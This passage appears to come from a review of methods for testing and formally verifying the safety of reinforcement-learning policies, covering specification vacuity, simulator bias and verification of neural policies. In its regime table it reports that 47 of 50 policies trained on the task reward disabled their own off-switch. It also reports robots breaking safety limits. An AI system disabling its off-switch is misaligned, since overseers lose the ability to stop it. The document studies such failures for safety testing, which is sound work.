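When two policies are otherwise equal, Bacchiani advises developers to prefer the one with the lower score, or to retrain towards a lower score. This advice is doubtful if the trigger is itself a hazard. A kitchen robot that never touches raw food has no need to sanitise its gripper, and training it to touch raw food would not make it safer. A high score means that evidence is missing, which is not necessarily a fault in the policy. Bacchiani also suggests adding tests that force the trigger, for example by starting the agent on the "act" square, and these would supply the missing evidence directly.

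### Successes that the environment forces

Passing a test doesn't count in a policy's favour if every policy would have passed, just as an unavoidable failure doesn't count against it. Suppose the truck starts at rest in cell 0 and the test lasts four steps. Even a truck that accelerates at every step reaches cells 1, 3, 6 and 10, so every policy meets the requirement "always position ≤ 10". The test becomes informative at the fifth step, when the accelerating truck reaches cell 15 and violates the requirement.

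For a single part of a formula, Bacchiani measures this with the environmental floor, the lowest vacuity score any policy can have while satisfying the formula with at least a chosen probability. If the floor is 1, no such policy ever uses the rule. In FrozenLake the floor is 0, so if a policy avoids "act", the environment didn't force it to.

The audit sorts results into six regimes. Bacchiani compared three training rewards: the ordinary task reward, a single reward for satisfying the formula, and a graded reward for getting closer to satisfying it.

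| Regime | Finding | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matched excess | Equally successful policies use the rule to different degrees, depending on the training reward | In FrozenLake, the single reward raised vacuity by 0.24 relative to comparable policies |
| Invariance | The rule plays the same role under every training reward | Every taxi policy avoided the warning that would have required a maintenance stop |
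| Attenuation | The rule's role varies, but the training reward doesn't explain why | Office robots collected coffee first or mail first, whatever their reward |
| Trade-off | The task reward and the formula favour different policies | With the task reward, 47 of 50 policies disabled their own off-switch |
| Learnability or stability split | A satisfying policy exists, but some rewards don't reliably lead to it | In a grid with bombs, the graded reward succeeded in 28 of 28 attempts and the other two in none |
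| Ablation hazard | Changing the formula and retraining would not be a valid experiment | Most parts of the published specifications that Bacchiani checked |

The off-switch task also makes some failures unavoidable. The policies that left the switch alone satisfied the formula in only half of their runs, and no policy could have done better.

Bacchiani applies the invariance label both when the floor shows that a rule's role is forced and when all the trained policies merely behave alike. The taxi result comes from 15 policies, which could all have made the same avoidable choice. Only a calculation over all possible policies can show that the environment left no alternative.

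### Why retraining can mislead

A developer might test whether a rule influenced training by removing it from the formula, retraining, and seeing whether the policy changes, but Bacchiani proves that this test can mislead. A policy that satisfies the original formula with certainty also satisfies the weaker one with certainty. If the reward depends only on satisfaction, that policy is optimal with or without the rule. The same is true of the paper's graded reward, because its intermediate rewards cancel out over a complete run.

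In FrozenLake, both paths are optimal with or without the reset rule. If the two training runs end up on different paths, the difference may come from how the learner happened to break a tie. If they end up on the same path, the rule may still have mattered, for example by steering the learner away from policies that visit "act" and never reset.

A valid experiment uses two objectives that no policy can satisfy together. Bacchiani trained 50 policies to visit "act" on the way to the goal and 50 to avoid it. All 100 policies learned their objectives, and the squares visited by the two groups differed far more than chance would explain (p = 0.0005).

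To see how often the simple experiment would be unsound, Bacchiani checked 173 published specifications for reinforcement learning, which contain 4,526 occurrences of formula parts. In 3,482 cases, weakening one part had the same effect as weakening another, so an experiment couldn't separate their effects. In 1,297 cases, some of which overlap with the first group, the formula could not be true without the part. Only 631 occurrences, or 14%, passed the screen. Bacchiani trained no policies on these specifications, so the result doesn't show that the other parts are useless or that policies satisfy them vacuously. All the experiments with trained policies used small environments, where exact calculation is possible. In larger ones, a tester could still estimate the vacuity score from sampled runs, but the floor would be much harder to find.

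### Formulas that leave something out

A rule can apply in every run and still be the wrong rule. GS and colleagues checked the same runs against a task condition and a safety limit, and the results were often very different:

| Simulated robot and training method | Failed the task | Broke the safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% |
| Four-legged robot, TRPO with a safety penalty | 0.8% | 0% |
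| Car, PPO | 0% | 19.5% |
| Car, PPO with a safety penalty | 10.1% | 3.7% |

A tester who checked only the task would have accepted the first robot, even though it broke the safety limit almost every time. Each policy was run 10,000 times, so the statistical error was already tiny, and more runs would only have made the tester more confident in wrongly accepting the robot.

The choice of cost limit can matter just as much. The safety penalty used in training was meant to keep the average safety cost of a run at 25 or less, while the test allowed each run a cost of up to 100. With small disturbances to the four-legged robot's sensors and motors, the upper bound on its failure rate averaged 3.2% under the test's limit, but would have averaged 79.5% under a limit of 25 per run.

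### Errors in the simulator

Clean simulated runs bound the failure rate in the simulator. To apply the result to a real vehicle, a tester also needs to know how far the two rates differ. Zhao and colleagues split the difference between a simulated and a real estimate into three parts:

difference = sampling error in simulation + simulator bias + sampling error on the road.

More runs reduce the sampling errors but leave the bias unchanged. In one made-up example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The test requires 95% confidence that the two estimates agree to within two percentage points, but these results give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulations raises the confidence to 91%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios, so more simulations can do little to reduce it. The simulator passes only after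 the developers improve it.

The method works in this example because near misses are common. If a car crashes once in a million scenarios, 500 road tests will almost certainly contain no crash, so the comparison can't distinguish an accurate simulator from one that never produces crashes. Equal failure rates can also come from entirely different failures. Zhao and colleagues add that missing a real hazard in the simulator is more serious than simulating a crash that could never happen on the road, because the missed hazard can kill someone and the impossible crash only wastes some engineering time.

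*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) compared simulation with reality by repeating simulated tests with a real car on a track. Two of the tests had violated the safety formula in simulation, and the car violated it in 5 of their 8 track runs. In one run, it braked, then kept inching forward while the pedestrian hesitated, and hit the pedestrian. In tests classed as safe or marginally safe in simulation, the car satisfied the formula in 93.3% of track runs and violated it in the rest, about one in 15.

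The distances were less reliable than the verdicts. In one test, the closest approach was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres on the track. In another, it varied from 3 to 14 metres between track runs. A robustness score of a few metres in this simulator would therefore not have been a dependable safety margin. There was time for only a few runs, so the study's percentages are rough.

### Bracketing a policy from both sides

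Sampling can't show that a failure is impossible, but a tester with a model of the environment can sometimes prove it without examining every decision. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, do this by calculating two probabilities of staying safe for every state. The optimistic estimate assumes that the policy makes the best possible choice wherever the tester hasn't yet checked it, and the pessimistic estimate assumes the worst. The tester sets a required probability and repeats four steps:

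1. Calculate both estimates for every state. If the pessimistic estimate meets the requirement, the policy is safe from that state. If the optimistic estimate falls short, it is unsafe.
2. Rank the states by how much the choice of action changes the optimistic estimate.
3. Ask the policy what it does in the highest-ranked states.
4. Remove the actions it didn't choose from the model, and start again.

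With reliable brakes, the truck's choice at position 5 and speed 1 doesn't matter at first, because the truck can still stop in time after any action. At (7, 2) and (9, 2), a wrong choice leaves the truck unable to stop in time, so the tester checks what the policy does in those states. The policy holds its speed in both and therefore passes cell 10. Accelerating at (5, 1) leads to (7, 2), which has now been found unsafe for this policy, so the choice at (5, 1) matters and the tester checks it in the next round.

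The method needed only 33 queries to get a complete answer for a neural network in a slippery grid with lava and 196 states. Querying states in random order took almost all 196. In a drone task, the method also separated avoidable failures from unavoidable ones. The drone had to avoid buildings with a probability of at least 95% in five levels of wind. At the three lowest levels, the policies were safe from every state where safety was possible. At the fourth level, there were 15 bug states, from which the policy failed to meet this requirement but another policy would have met it. At the highest level, there were 775.

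For very large models, Pranger and colleagues group similar states and test only a fifth of each group. If any tested state fails, the whole group counts as unsafe; otherwise it counts as safe. In the game *Atari Skiing*, with groups of about 25 states, this reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five and the running time from 127 to 86 minutes. But a group that counts as safe may still contain an unsafe state that wasn't tested, so the result is no longer a proof.

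### Models built from recordings

Pranger and colleagues' importance-driven testing needs a model with all transition probabilities. In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) instead build a model from recorded runs. They group similar states into clusters, estimate how often the policy moves from one cluster to another, and give the resulting graph to a model checker. If the checker finds no violation, the policy may still be unsafe, because the recordings may lack the dangerous transitions. They therefore go on to search for failures in states that look risky or that the recordings rarely cover.

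They treat a violation in the graph as proof that the policy is unsafe, but the graph can contain paths that no real run follows. Suppose one truck enters the cluster "position 7 to 10" slowly and stops, while another enters it fast and passes the limit. The graph then contains a path from the slow truck's start to the fast truck's failure. Their guarantee about finding missed violations also assumes that the graph covers everything the policy can reach, which sparse recordings can't ensure.

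### Verifying the network itself

In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) avoid both problems by building the groups from an exact model and the network's decisions. Their environments can be both probabilistic and non-deterministic. For example, a truck might have brakes with a known failure rate and an unpredictable driver ahead. The method finds the highest probability of failure that any behaviour of the other driver could cause, with no limit on the length of the run.

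The method groups states by simple conditions and allows a move between two groups if the policy can make that move from at least one state in the first. If the failure probability stays within the permitted limit even in this overly permissive model, the policy's does too. Otherwise, the method checks whether the policy can actually produce the model's dangerous runs. If it can't, the method adds conditions that split the groups further.

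The single condition "position above 10" isn't enough for the tested truck policy with reliable brakes, because it puts all the states that haven't failed into one group, from which failure looks possible. Adding "speed at most 1" puts the slow states in their own group, and no move leads out of it.

Vinzent and colleagues completed the analysis for 16 of 32 combinations of task and network within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. General-purpose model checkers solved only one of the 32. For one network that stacks four blocks, Vinzent and colleagues showed that the worst-case probability of failure was between 17% and 19%. For all four Transport networks, they learned only that it was between 10% and 100%. The experiments show that the method can measure danger, but because the lowest upper bound was 19%, they do not yet show that it can certify a network with a very low risk.

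The table compares what the two approaches have handled:

| Method | Environment | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Importance-driven testing | 196 states | Network with three convolutional layers |
| Importance-driven testing | 25,517 states | Drone controllers designed for safety |
| Importance-driven testing, also with grouping | About 2.2 million states | Published policy for *Atari Skiing* |
| Probabilistic predicate abstraction | Up to eight blocks, a sliding-tile puzzle and Transport, all with too many states to list | Networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each |

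Importance-driven testing uses only the policy's decisions, so the size of the network hardly matters, but the tester has to calculate estimates for every state. Predicate abstraction avoids listing the states but has to analyze every neuron. Both methods have so far worked only with finite sets of states, and both papers list continuous ones as future work.
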